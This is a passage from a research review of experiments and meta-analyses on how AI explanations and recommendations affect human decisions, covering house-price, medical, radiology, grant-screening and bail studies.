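Suppose 60% of high-priced houses are well built, compared with 20% of other houses. The ratio is 3, and its natural logarithm gives good construction a weight of 1.10 in favor of "high". If 10% of high-priced houses are this old, compared with 40% of others, age has a weight of −1.39. If 50% of high-priced houses are in popular areas, compared with 25% of others, location has a weight of 0.69. Treating the facts as independent, the system adds the weights and gets 0.41, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.5. If a third of all houses are high-priced, the odds of a high price rise from 1:2 to 3:4, a probability of 43%.

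The participant sees that the case for "high" depends on construction and location outweighing age. If she knows that buyers in this town like old houses, she can discount the bar for age. If the AI had just recommended "medium" and explained why, she would have seen only the evidence about "medium".

Le and colleagues also built a tool of this kind for skin cancer, described in *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024). A doctor uploads a picture of a lesion and selects one of seven diagnoses. The tool marks features of the picture that count for or against that diagnosis and shows similar examples from other patients. In one version, the features have numbers instead of names, so the doctor has to work out what each one represents. The researchers tested the accuracy of the underlying models but not whether the tool helps doctors.

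### Two tests with opposite results

In the house-price experiment, 302 people each judged 12 houses. One group saw a recommendation with the evidence about it, a second saw the same evidence without the recommendation, and a third saw evidence about all three price ranges. The system was wrong about half of the houses. The d' and c values are calculated from the other figures.

| Display | Agreed with right AI answers | Agreed with wrong AI answers | d' | c | Brier score |
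|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and evidence | 82% | 74% | 0.28 | −0.78 | 0.29 |
| Evidence only, for the hidden answer | 59% | 54% | 0.12 | −0.16 | 0.30 |
| Evidence for all three answers | 76% | 53% | 0.61 | −0.39 | 0.27 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a person gave and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. People who saw evidence for all three answers had the best scores, though by a small margin. Their d' was about twice that of people who saw the explained recommendation, and every group took about 18 minutes.

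The advantage of the three-answer display depends on how often the system is wrong. Compared with an explained recommendation, the display reduced agreement with wrong answers by about 21 percentage points and with right answers by about seven. If the system were right about 80 of every 100 houses, people using the display would lose about five right answers and avoid at most four wrong ones. When the system is right more than roughly 76% of the time, the recommendation would lead to more correct decisions, but the display could still be better if the errors the recommendation causes are much more serious than those it prevents.

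The group with a hidden recommendation did worst, which seems to contradict Gajos and Mamykina. Le and colleagues point out that a fact about avocados points almost directly to a meal, whereas participants in their own study saw bars for and against an answer without knowing which answer it was. Many ignored the bars and judged the house on their own. Leaving out the recommendation helps only if people can still tell which answer the evidence is about.

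In a second experiment, Le and colleagues asked 95 other people to explain their choices. People with evidence for every answer mentioned it more often than people in the other groups, and some described comparing the answers. One wrote, "I was choosing between high and medium", and then weighed the facts for each. These comments are some of the best evidence that a display can make people consider alternatives. But having to explain a choice also makes people think, so the researchers kept these participants out of the main experiment.

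The display did not help people when the evidence was misleading. For one house, everyone chose "medium" when the correct answer was "high". All the evidence supported "medium" and was strongly against "high".

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. In the experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income, using 20 facts such as age, education and working hours. They could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accurate estimates. One group had to click buttons to see the evidence for and against an above-median income.

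| Group | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in Brier score were not significant (p = 0.154), but people who requested the evidence had the worst average, close to the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. Each person gave only four estimates, so the scores vary a great deal by luck.

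Some people may not have looked at the evidence, but that can explain only part of the result, because 63% of those who had to request it opened both sides every time. Many clicked the two buttons within seconds of each other, so they may not have read one side before opening the other. But people in the evidence-only group had all the evidence on the screen from the start, and they did not do reliably better than people without AI either.

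The number of possible answers may matter more. With only two answers, evidence against a high income is evidence for a low one, so the display gives people much the same information as an ordinary feature-based explanation with the recommendation removed. In the house-price experiment, each of the three answers had its own pattern of evidence, and people could see that two of them were almost equally plausible. The AI in Kornowicz's experiment was also not much better than the participants. About 44% of people without help beat it, so participants had little to gain from its evidence.

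Kornowicz asked people afterwards how they made their decisions. People without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 facts about the person they were judging, while those who could request evidence mentioned 1.6. Kornowicz suggests that people left some of the thinking to the AI even when it gave no recommendation. They may also have written less about individual facts because they had the AI to write about.

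### The threshold for "yes" in the word experiment

In Benk and Miller's word experiment, the AI was right 70% of the time, and its recommendations made people more willing to say that a theme was present. Their criterion for saying so was 0.19 lower than unaided people's when the recommendation came without an explanation, and 0.34 lower when it came with one. With hypothesis-driven support, the criterion was only 0.09 lower, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.137).

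A fifth group saw a recommendation and could also explore other interpretations. Their criterion fell by 0.21, about as much as with a bare recommendation. The experiment came closest to testing Miller's claim directly here, because people could explore alternatives with or without a recommendation. The result suggests that the chance to explore does not cancel the effect of a recommendation. But the gap between 0.21 and 0.09 is small, and the paper compares each group with unaided people, which doesn't establish that the two groups differed.

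Benk and Miller call the change a "hidden bias", but a lower criterion was not necessarily worse here. Unaided people had a very cautious estimated criterion of 1.16. If their d' had been 1, a value chosen only for illustration, they would have found about 25% of the themes that were present and wrongly reported 5% of the absent ones. At the same d', people with explained recommendations would have found 37% and wrongly reported 9%. If half of the themes were present, accuracy would have risen from 60% to 64%. A forensic analyst who might accuse an innocent person has good reason to prefer the more cautious criterion, but someone screening for a treatable disease does not.

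The task may also partly explain the starting point. People who said a theme was present had to pick out the words that supported it, so "no" was the easier answer. If unaided people say "present" much less often than the AI does, anyone who follows the AI some of the time will say it more often, and their criterion will fall even if they judge the words exactly as before.

Other results from the experiment are more useful for judging whether people were thinking. Participants did ten rounds with feedback and then ten without. Those given a recommendation, with or without an explanation, lowered their criterion in the second half, while unaided people and those with hypothesis-driven support did not. Discrimination improved in every group, most of all with hypothesis-driven support, perhaps because people who explored the evidence learned more about the task, as in the experiments on meals.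 Knowledge of the task improved people's discrimination but did not affect their criterion. However, the participants were members of the public, not professionals.

### Reflection, delay and what people would choose

These designs do not seem to work only by slowing people down, because longer decisions were generally no better. How people use the time seems to matter more than how much they take. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people took much longer with hypothesis-driven support than with a bare recommendation and were no more accurate. Kornowicz's participants also spent more time with evidence but gained nothing measurable, while Le's gained without taking longer. In Ghosh's experiment, both kinds of question interrupted people, but one group accepted more faulty work than the other.

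The evidence that people reflected is strongest in experiments where they had to use the information to reach an answer, as with the facts about meals and the evidence for three house prices. Those experiments found signs of thinking besides the final choice, such as learning and written comparisons. The signs are weaker for waiting and deciding first. Deciding first did not help people learn from the explanation, and Gajos and Mamykina suggest that it reduces overreliance because people think more about what they already know. That can help an experienced loan officer, but it would help a new one less because she has little knowledge to draw on.

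Researchers could separate the effects of waiting and thinking by giving everyone the same 30 seconds before a recommendation appears. One group would see a progress bar, another would write down an answer, and a third would write the best reason for each answer. If all three groups rejected wrong advice equally often, the pause alone would be enough. *Supporting Reflection and Forward Looking Reasoning* (Fischer et al., 2026) proposes a scale for measuring engagement during the decision, which would help show whether the groups had also thought differently.

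People's preferences are a poor guide to which designs work. Ghosh's participants found the what-if questions more helpful than the search for assumptions, but they accepted more faulty work after answering the questions. Given a choice, many people will probably take the recommendation. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants in simulated medical emergencies preferred AI information with a recommendation to no AI support. Several said that a recommendation that conflicted with their first decision had made them reconsider, so a recommendation can sometimes prompt the reflection these designs are meant to produce.

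Professionals may accept more friction than consumers. Riva, interviewed in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, expects doctors and lawyers to tolerate such designs when the stakes are high, but users to abandon them for routine decisions. De Jong is less confident about workplaces that measure speed, because a competing tool can offer the same advice without the delay. Experts may also find it tedious or insulting to have a system tell them to think.

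A 30-second wait per application adds 25 minutes to the day of a loan officer who reviews 50. De Jong also warns that people may get used to prompts for reflection, as they do to repeated computer warnings, and learn to answer them without thinking. Most experiments have lasted a single session, so there is little evidence of how the officer would use the wait after a month.

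## Studies of professionals using AI advice

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or members of the public paid a few dollars. Professionals might respond differently. They know the field, so they can check more of an explanation, and they are accountable for their mistakes, so they have more reason to check. On the cost-benefit account, both differences should reduce overreliance. But professionals also have little time for each case and more confidence in their own opinion, so they may dismiss good advice that a layperson would have accepted.

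### Screening proposals for MIT Solve

In a field trial, researchers randomly assign people to different kinds of advice while they do real work. The field trial most relevant to explanations took place at MIT Solve, which runs yearly competitions for projects with a social purpose. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, recruited 228 screeners for the first round of a competition on health equity. The screeners judged whether 48 real proposals met the minimum standard to go on to the next round, making 3,002 decisions in total.

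The language model GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each proposal. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no AI help, the recommendation alone, and the recommendation with a written rationale.

Only 72 of the 228 screeners were experts by the researchers' definition, meaning they were connected with MIT Solve as employees, sponsors or reviewers. The other 156 were volunteers from the wider community, though news coverage calls all 228 experienced. In the 2024 draft, the effects were much the same in both groups, which is some evidence that knowing the competition did not protect people from them.

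The researchers' account of the results has changed considerably. The 2024 draft was mostly about agreement with the AI. The 2025 conference paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, added a comparison of decision quality. Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026) and Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* describe the newest version, in which the researchers judge rationales more harshly.

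| Version | Agreement with the AI | Quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Rationales raised it by 12 points for subjective criteria, with no significant difference for objective ones | Not among the main findings |
| 2025 | Screeners with AI agreed with it more, especially when rejecting | Both kinds of advice beat no AI, and rationales added nothing |
| 2026 | Rationales made screeners follow "reject" more often | Bare recommendations improved decisions, but recommendations with rationales did not |

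All the versions describe the same experiment, so the change presumably comes from the analysis, for instance how the researchers defined a good decision. Both later versions report that rationales brought no improvement over a recommendation alone. Only the newest version reports that rationales cancel the benefit of having advice, so that claim deserves more caution.

Okoone reports that screeners' decisions matched the AI's about 75% of the time when they had its advice, with or without a rationale, and 54% of the time when they had none. (The conference abstract gives the increase as "19%", while the working-paper version by Lane and Boussioux (2025) gives it as 19 percentage points, which fits these figures much better.) If rationales left overall agreement about the same, they can't have made screeners much more compliant in general. They seem to have changed which recommendations screeners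 followed, with more agreement on "reject" and perhaps a little less on "pass". As a result, screeners let fewer weak proposals through and turned down more good ones.

These two mistakes have very different consequences in a first round. If a weak proposal advances, someone reads it again and can still stop it, but nobody looks again at a good proposal that fails, so the organisation never finds out what it lost or that some of the AI's rejections were wrong. Similarly, a bank that wrongly refuses a loan can't observe whether the applicant would have repaid. A fraud investigator may face the opposite balance, since a needless check does little harm compared with a missed fraud. According to Okoone, the researchers think explanations could be useful in such work because they make people more cautious.

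The researchers attribute the asymmetry to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good news, and add that a written reason gives the screener a ready justification for saying no. The rules of the task may also have contributed. Because one serious fault is enough to fail a proposal, a rationale for "fail" can cite a specific fault, but a rationale for "pass" has to cover every criterion, so it is harder to write convincingly.

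Four experts decided which proposals should have advanced, and the 2026 version counts a screener's decision as correct if it matched theirs. This benchmark can show whether advice moved screeners towards expert judgement, but not whether a proposal would have improved anyone's health. If the four experts shared a preference for conventional projects, rejecting a brilliant but unconventional proposal would count as correct.

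Each proposal also received an average of about 63 decisions, so if the experts misjudged one proposal, that would affect about 2% of the data. Because there were only 48 proposals, the results are less certain than 3,002 decisions would normally make them. This matters most for the 2025 abstract's suggestion that rationales may increase the rejection of unconventional proposals with high potential, since there can only have been a few of those.

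The 2026 version attributes the harm to a loss of "productive overrides", in which a screener notices that the AI is wrong and overrules it. On this account, screeners read the rationale instead of checking the proposal. This seems to conflict with the 2024 draft, in which screeners who clicked more while considering a "fail" on objective grounds were more likely to overrule it, especially when they had a rationale. Both could be true if a rationale gives the few screeners who examine it something to disagree with and gives the rest a reason to stop looking. But nobody assigned screeners to click more, and someone who already disagrees with the AI has more reason to search the file for support.

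What professionals say about explanations also doesn't reliably predict how they respond to them. In the eye-tracking study by Rollwagen and colleagues, four of the 16 hospital staff said that explanations made them more willing to act on the advice, but the group accepted no more advice with explanations than without them.

Another field experiment suggests that the AI's quality matters as well as its explanations. In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, which HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* revisits, recruiters assessed job applications with AI help. Recruiters with a better AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those with a weaker one. This fits the cost-benefit account, which predicts that the loan officer will stop checking once her system is right 90% of the time. The experiment did not vary explanations, but it shows that paid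 professionals also check less when the AI seems good enough.

### Medical students choosing a drug

Diagnostic experiments take place outside the real workplace, but their cases have known answers, so researchers can separate the effect of good advice from the effect of bad advice. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind, in which 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth year made 3,855 decisions.

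Each student answered 15 exam questions that described a patient and listed five drugs, one of which was correct. The student divided 100 points among the drugs, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and divided the points again. About half the students also saw the AI's reasoning. In one question, about a 68-year-old man who had survived a heart attack, the reasoning compared three of his blood-fat readings with recommended levels before favouring a statin. Students earned about $15 on average, several times the local hourly minimum wage, and accurate answers increased a donation to patients with the nerve disease ALS.

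Accuracy here means the number of points a student finally gave to the correct drug.

| Advice | AI right (73% of cases) | AI wrong (27% of cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 87.4 | 14.3 |
| With explanation | 93.7 | 9.4 |
| Difference | +6.3 | −4.9 |

If p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, the average gain from adding explanations is

gain = 6.3p − 4.9(1 − p)

When the AI is right 73% of the time (p = 0.73), explanations raise average accuracy by 4.6 − 1.3, or about 3.3 points. The gain falls to zero when p is 4.9 / (6.3 + 4.9), or about 0.44. If the two effects stayed the same size, explanations would therefore raise average accuracy whenever the AI was right more than 44% of the time.

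They probably wouldn't stay the same, because students who kept meeting wrong answers would come to trust the AI less, whether or not it explained its answers, and a weaker AI might also write worse explanations. The break-even point also compares explained advice only with unexplained advice. When the AI is right 44% of the time, the figures in the table give an average of about 46 points with either kind. The same students had answered 61.7% of an earlier set of questions correctly on their own, so they would have done better to ignore the AI. By the same rough method, advice begins to beat that score when the AI is right about 62% of the time with explanations and about 65% without them. The comparison is imprecise because students probably do worse than usual on the questions the AI gets wrong.

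The AI's actual accuracy was 73%, so a student who put all 100 points on its choice every time would have averaged about 73. Students averaged about 68 without explanations and about 71 with them. The explanations brought students closer to the score they could have had by copying the AI, much as the persuasive explanation did in the loan example.

The averages don't show the large effects on students who disagreed with the AI. The next table divides the cases by whether the student's first choice was correct and shows the points students put on the correct drug after the advice.

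| Student's first choice | AI's advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2 | 96.8 |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7 | 21.3 |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6 | 88.4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9 | 3.6 |

Explanations helped mistaken students and harmed correct ones by almost the same amount, about 14 points. There is an overall gain mainly because a fairly accurate AI corrects more people than it misleads. The table also shows that unexplained wrong advice can do a lot of damage, since it left students who had initially favoured the right drug with only 35.7 points on it.

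Khanna and colleagues also inferred how accurate each student believed the AI to be from how far the student's points moved. When the AI was right, students with explanations moved their points as if it were right 88% of the time, which is 15 percentage points too high. Students without explanations moved theirs as if it were right 84% of the time, so explanations account for only about four percentage points of the excess.

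The researchers also conclude that explanations impair discernment, because explanations increased how many points students moved, and the increase was larger when the advice was wrong than when it was right. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because when the AI was right, many students had already chosen its drug and had few points left to move.

Some students saw advice in the form "70% B, 30% A" instead of a single recommendation. When the AI was wrong, explanations reduced the points these students kept on the right drug by 6.6, compared with 3.1 for students who saw one recommendation. The paper concludes that probabilities make the harm worse, but its margins of error are too wide to show that the two losses differ. Students who saw probabilities also kept more points on the right drug to begin with. Even with an explanation, they kept 11.6 points on it when the AI was wrong,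 slightly more than the 10.4 that students kept after a single recommendation with no explanation.

The paper calls its participants physicians and refers to one group as "humble experts". These were the more able students who were unsure of their answers, and they scored 12.4 points lower with explanations when the AI was wrong. Their results show that ability alone doesn't protect people from being misled, but they had passed no specialist exams and were answering test questions, so a doctor with 20 years of practice might react differently. The researchers propose showing explanations only when the AI is very confident. That would help if the AI's confidence reliably distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but when the AI was confident and wrong, the doctor would see the wrong answer alongside its most persuasive text.

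### Chest X-rays, skin images and brain scans

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to read written descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure and judge how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. The clinicians saw some cases with a normal AI model and others with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in very old patients. The models' explanations were heat maps over the chest X-ray.

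| AI help | Accuracy compared with no AI (73.0%) |
|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 points |
| Normal model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The heat maps highlighted parts of the image that had nothing to do with the disease, which was supposed to help clinicians catch the biased model. With the heat maps, clinicians recovered only about two of the 11 lost points, a difference that could be due to chance. Many may not have been looking for the bias, because two thirds of them did not know that AI models could be biased in this way.

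The results fit Fok and Weld's argument that exposing a bad reason rarely improves a decision. Unlike the written explanations in the drug experiment, the heat maps did not make wrong advice more harmful, perhaps because a heat map contains no argument that could persuade a doubtful reader.

Vignettes like these take a few minutes each, and a wrong answer harms no patient. The experiment can show what clinicians conclude from a given display, but at a bedside they could also order another test, call a colleague or wait.

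HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* describes research published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Clinicians resisted wrong AI guidance fairly well and did best when they saw only the model's prediction, without an explanation. People relied on the AI more when they saw explanations before making their own assessment. The research also found that a model that was fairer across skin tones was more accurate, so improving the advice helped more in this study than adding explanations.

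The same research can help clinicians decide when to disagree with the AI. The AI did better than people when the signs of disease were subtle, but worse when an image had unusual features or contained something irrelevant. A dermatologist who knows this has a reason, independent of the AI's explanation, to overrule it on particular images.

A study of head scans found a more favourable result for explanations. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, had 125 people from ten countries look for bleeding in 50 scans. Fifty of the participants were radiologists, and the rest were other doctors and medical trainees. Everyone reviewed each scan three times in separate sessions: alone, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus marks on the scan. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the trial in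 2026.

The AI was right in 80% of cases. Rejecting its correct advice lowered diagnostic performance more than following its wrong advice did, and people rejected correct advice mostly when they were uncertain. The marks reduced this underreliance, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding.

Part of the explanation for the greater harm is arithmetic. With 50 scans, an AI of this accuracy gives 40 right answers and ten wrong ones. Suppose a reader rejects 20% of the right answers and follows 60% of the wrong ones. She makes eight mistakes by rejecting good advice and six by following bad advice, although she is three times as likely to go wrong when the AI does. In general, underreliance causes more errors whenever

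p(1 − H) > (1 − p)F

where H and F are again the shares of right and wrong answers that people accept. If the AI were right only half the time, the same reader would make five mistakes by rejecting good advice and 15 by following bad advice. The finding is important for hospitals with accurate AI, but it doesn't mean that doctors in general are too suspicious.

The benefit of the marks is harder to measure. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that correct advice with marks multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. That would raise a reader's accuracy from 80% to about 88%, for example. But some of this gain comes from the prediction rather than the marks, and the figure excludes cases in which the advice was wrong. People rated marked advice as slightly more useful than predictions alone, but it did not reliably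 save them time.

Like a route drawn on a maze, a mark on a brain scan is easier to check than a paragraph about a drug. If the AI marks a suspected bleed, a radiologist can look there and decide whether it is blood. This would explain why the marks were most useful on hard scans with a bleed. On a scan without one, there is nothing to mark, and the doctor must still search the whole image. A mark is harder to check than a maze route, though, because a shadow can look like blood and a trainee may see what the mark suggests.

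The average effect of explanations is also misleading because individual doctors respond to them differently. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues tested an AI that estimated fetal age from ultrasound images and explained its estimate by showing similar images. Clinicians varied in how much they trusted and relied on it, and some did worse with explanations than without them. A hospital that adopts explanations because they help on average may therefore make some of its staff less accurate.

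### Dismissed advice

The brain-scan trial shows that professionals lose accuracy when they reject good advice, but they may have thought carefully about that advice or not at all. Data from real courts suggest that many rejections are poor decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, studied American judges who saw an algorithm's recommendation when deciding on bail. 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done when they overruled it, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices.

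The stakes were real, since a judge's decision can send someone to jail or release someone who then commits a crime. But the evidence is incomplete in a way that laboratory evidence is not. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so Angelova and colleagues had to estimate this with statistical methods. The remaining 10% of judges did no worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, so a rule against overrides would have prevented some good decisions as well as bad ones. Court records do not show how long a judge thought before an override, or what reasons she considered.

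*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is an observational study of radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. The departments used AI tools to diagnose breast and lung cancer and to estimate children's bone age. The tools' results often differed from the radiologist's first judgement and came without explanation, which left the radiologists less certain.

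In two of the three departments that Lebovitz and colleagues studied, radiologists did not use the AI's results in their final judgements. In the third, they regularly did, because they had developed ways to question those results and relate them to what they could see for themselves. The researchers call this "engaged augmentation".

The study supports the fear that professionals will set aside opaque advice, but it also shows that they don't always do so. All three departments had opaque tools, so something else must explain why they responded differently, perhaps the task, the tool or the time available. Explanations might have helped the other two departments, but no department had an explained version for comparison. The observers described in detail how people handled disagreement, which an experiment with a yes-or-no answer would have missed. They could not tell how many diagnoses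 would have been better if the radiologists had given the advice more weight.

Miller gives a reason why experienced professionals make poor use of unexplained advice. Without an explanation, a doctor has no information about whether a particular recommendation is sound, so she can only weigh her general opinion of the tool against her own opinion of the case. Because her opinion of the tool doesn't change from one patient to the next, an expert tends to follow her own judgement every time, while a novice tends to follow the machine.

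Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, watched 24 intensive-care clinicians think aloud while using an AI that recommended treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Explanations generally increased the clinicians' confidence in the AI, but how far they followed its specific recommendations varied widely. Some ignored the advice and some trusted it. Many followed one part of a recommendation, rejected another and postponed a third, which the researchers call negotiation. The usual measures of reliance do not record this behavior.

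A clinician might agree, for example, that a patient needs a drug to raise his blood pressure, but start with a lower dose and check again in an hour. She has considered the advice, but a measure of agreement would probably count her as rejecting it. Decisions about sepsis are also hard to score for accuracy, because doctors disagree about the best treatment and a patient can die after a reasonable decision. Sivaraman and colleagues could not mark the clinicians' choices as right or wrong, so the study doesn't show that negotiation leads to better care.

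The other experiments provide firmer evidence that explanations can make people consider unwelcome advice, or at least accept it. The marks on brain scans made readers less likely to reject correct predictions. Explanations also moved medical students who had chosen the wrong drug about 14 points further towards the right one. But when the AI was wrong, explanations moved students who had chosen the right drug away from it by about as much. The marks on the scans may have worked better because they directed doctors back to the patient's image, where they could check the advice.

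Prejudice against machines seems to explain less of the rejection. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* reports an experiment in which physicians rated the quality of X-ray advice from an AI and from a human source. The source made little difference to their ratings, and the researchers found no convincing sign of algorithm aversion or its opposite. Doctors outside radiology may have the most to gain from explained advice on these images because they have less expertise of their own, but this also makes them less able to notice when the advice is wrong.

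Advice can also affect people who reject it. Soleimanof and Neufeld tested this in 2026 with 440 people, according to *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026). The participants were players in a money-sharing game, not professionals at work, although some coverage discusses the results in connection with managers. After a short conversation with another player, each person predicted how much money the other had given and rated their own confidence. They then saw an estimate labelled as coming from an AI, which the researchers had set above or below the prediction.

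People were less confident after this advice, and confidence fell more among those who rejected the advice than among those who accepted it. So people who kept their answer had not necessarily ignored the advice. However, every group received advice, so some of the fall might have come from asking people to rate the same prediction twice.

How well people judged their own accuracy also mattered. Among those whose confidence matched their accuracy, 48% of the unsure ones moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of the confident ones. The gap was smaller among people whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. A doctor who knows which of her diagnoses are likely to be wrong could listen to even unexplained advice on those cases and overrule it on the others. The AI in this game gave no reasons, and its estimates contained no information about the other player, so the experiment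 can't show whether an explanation would have helped people decide when to listen.

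## What pooled analyses show

Across the experiments so far, explanations have improved decisions, worsened them and made no difference. A meta-analysis combines many such results into one estimate. Because experiments measure performance on different scales, the researcher first converts each result into a standardised effect size:

g = (average with explanations − average without) / standard deviation

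The standard deviation measures how much individual participants differ. If it is ten percentage points, and explanations raise loan officers' average accuracy from 74% to 75%, the effect size, g, is 0.1. Researchers then average the effect sizes, giving more weight to the more precise ones. A random-effects model estimates the average true effect while allowing that effect to differ between experiments, as it presumably does between a maze task and a biography task. Researchers can also rate each study's risk of bias, for instance by checking how participants were assigned to groups and whether any were dropped afterwards. They can then check whether studies with a higher risk of bias report larger effects.

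### A small average gain

The first meta-analysis of explained advice, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), pooled only nine articles, on tasks such as predicting reoffending, spotting toxic comments and judging the fat content of meals. Eleven comparisons, with 999 observations, set explained advice against unexplained advice. The average effect on accuracy was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30, so the result is compatible with either a useful benefit or some harm. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new experiment would probably fall between −0.59 and 0.74, a very wide range.

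Haag had three times as many articles, 27 in all, which contained 33 studies. The comparison of explained with unexplained advice included 7,706 participants. The average effect was 0.09 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16. If the standard deviation is ten percentage points, that is about one more correct decision in every 100.

Haag's result is statistically significant, unlike the 2022 result, but the estimate has barely changed. Its interval is a third as wide, which makes a large average benefit or an average harm much less likely. The two analyses share some articles, so the second does not independently confirm the first. They also separate explained from unexplained advice differently. Schemmer and colleagues listed confidence scores among the explained forms, whereas Haag's unexplained group includes some advice with a confidence score.

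Haag also compared explained advice with no AI help, using 4,589 participants, and found a much larger effect of 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76). Most of that gain presumably comes from the AI's answer, since adding an explanation improves results so little.

The next table divides the comparison of explained with unexplained advice by risk of bias and by type of explanation.

| Studies | Effect of adding explanations | 95% interval |
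|---|---|---|
| All | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Feature-based explanations | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Example-based explanations | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual explanations | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The effect grows with the risk of bias, and the difference between the three groups is significant (p = 0.02), but the largest figure is based on only four studies. (The paper also gives p = 0.02 for the middle group's own effect, which doesn't fit an interval that includes zero.) Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect falls from 0.09 to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15, and is no longer significant. For a bank deciding whether to add explanations, the two figures are practically the same.

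Haag found no significant difference between the types of explanation (p = 0.49) and concluded that type alone doesn't explain why results vary. The intervals for examples and counterfactuals are wide enough to hide a moderate difference, so the types may not be equally useful. But cognitive fit theory, which Haag draws on, gives a good reason why type might matter little. It holds that people perform better when the form of the information suits the task. In the maze experiments, a drawn route and a written list of directions gave the same information, and only the drawing reduced overreliance. Similarly, "feature-based" covers both displays that people can check at a glance and ones they can't check at all. Haag did not sort the studies by how easily people could check the explanation, so the result does not test the verifiability account.

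### Feedback and the best of human or AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, set a harder standard. They compared people using AI with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, and called any gain over that score synergy. In one experiment they cite, an AI was right 73% of the time on two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy it. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

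"When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful" (Vaccaro et al., 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Whether the AI explained its advice made no significant difference to either result, and the paper suggests that researchers give explanations less attention.

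The evidence doesn't fully support that advice. Haag compared groups within the same experiments, but Vaccaro and colleagues compared all the explained conditions with all the unexplained ones, which often came from different experiments. If researchers tended to add explanations to harder tasks, for example, the comparison could hide a real benefit.

A null result can also come from pooling two kinds of experiment with opposite results. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 papers and found that participants learned the right answers as they went along in only ten. The researchers expected this to matter because an explanation can point people to relevant facts, but people need feedback to find out whether those facts, and the AI, are reliable.

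| Conditions with explanations | Number of effect sizes | Synergy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

The difference between the rows is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. In conditions without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. The pattern remained when the researchers accounted, one at a time, for the other features that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded, such as the type of task.

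*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, a December 2025 preprint, concluded that explanations are useful for synergy "only when" people can learn from feedback. The published version changed "only" to "mainly". That change was right, but the data don't adequately support even "mainly". The estimate for explanations with feedback is not clearly different from zero, and it rests on just four papers, according to the preprint's list. No experiment in the collection gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others.

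One of those four papers covers beer reviews, Amazon reviews and law-school questions, which are the tasks in Bansal's experiment. In that experiment, people with AI help beat both the AI and unaided people, but explanations added no significant gain. Its results would therefore count as synergy with explanations and feedback, even though the explanations did not produce the synergy. The negative synergy in the other row of the table doesn't show that explanations did harm, since people can do worse than a very accurate AI whether or not it gives reasons.

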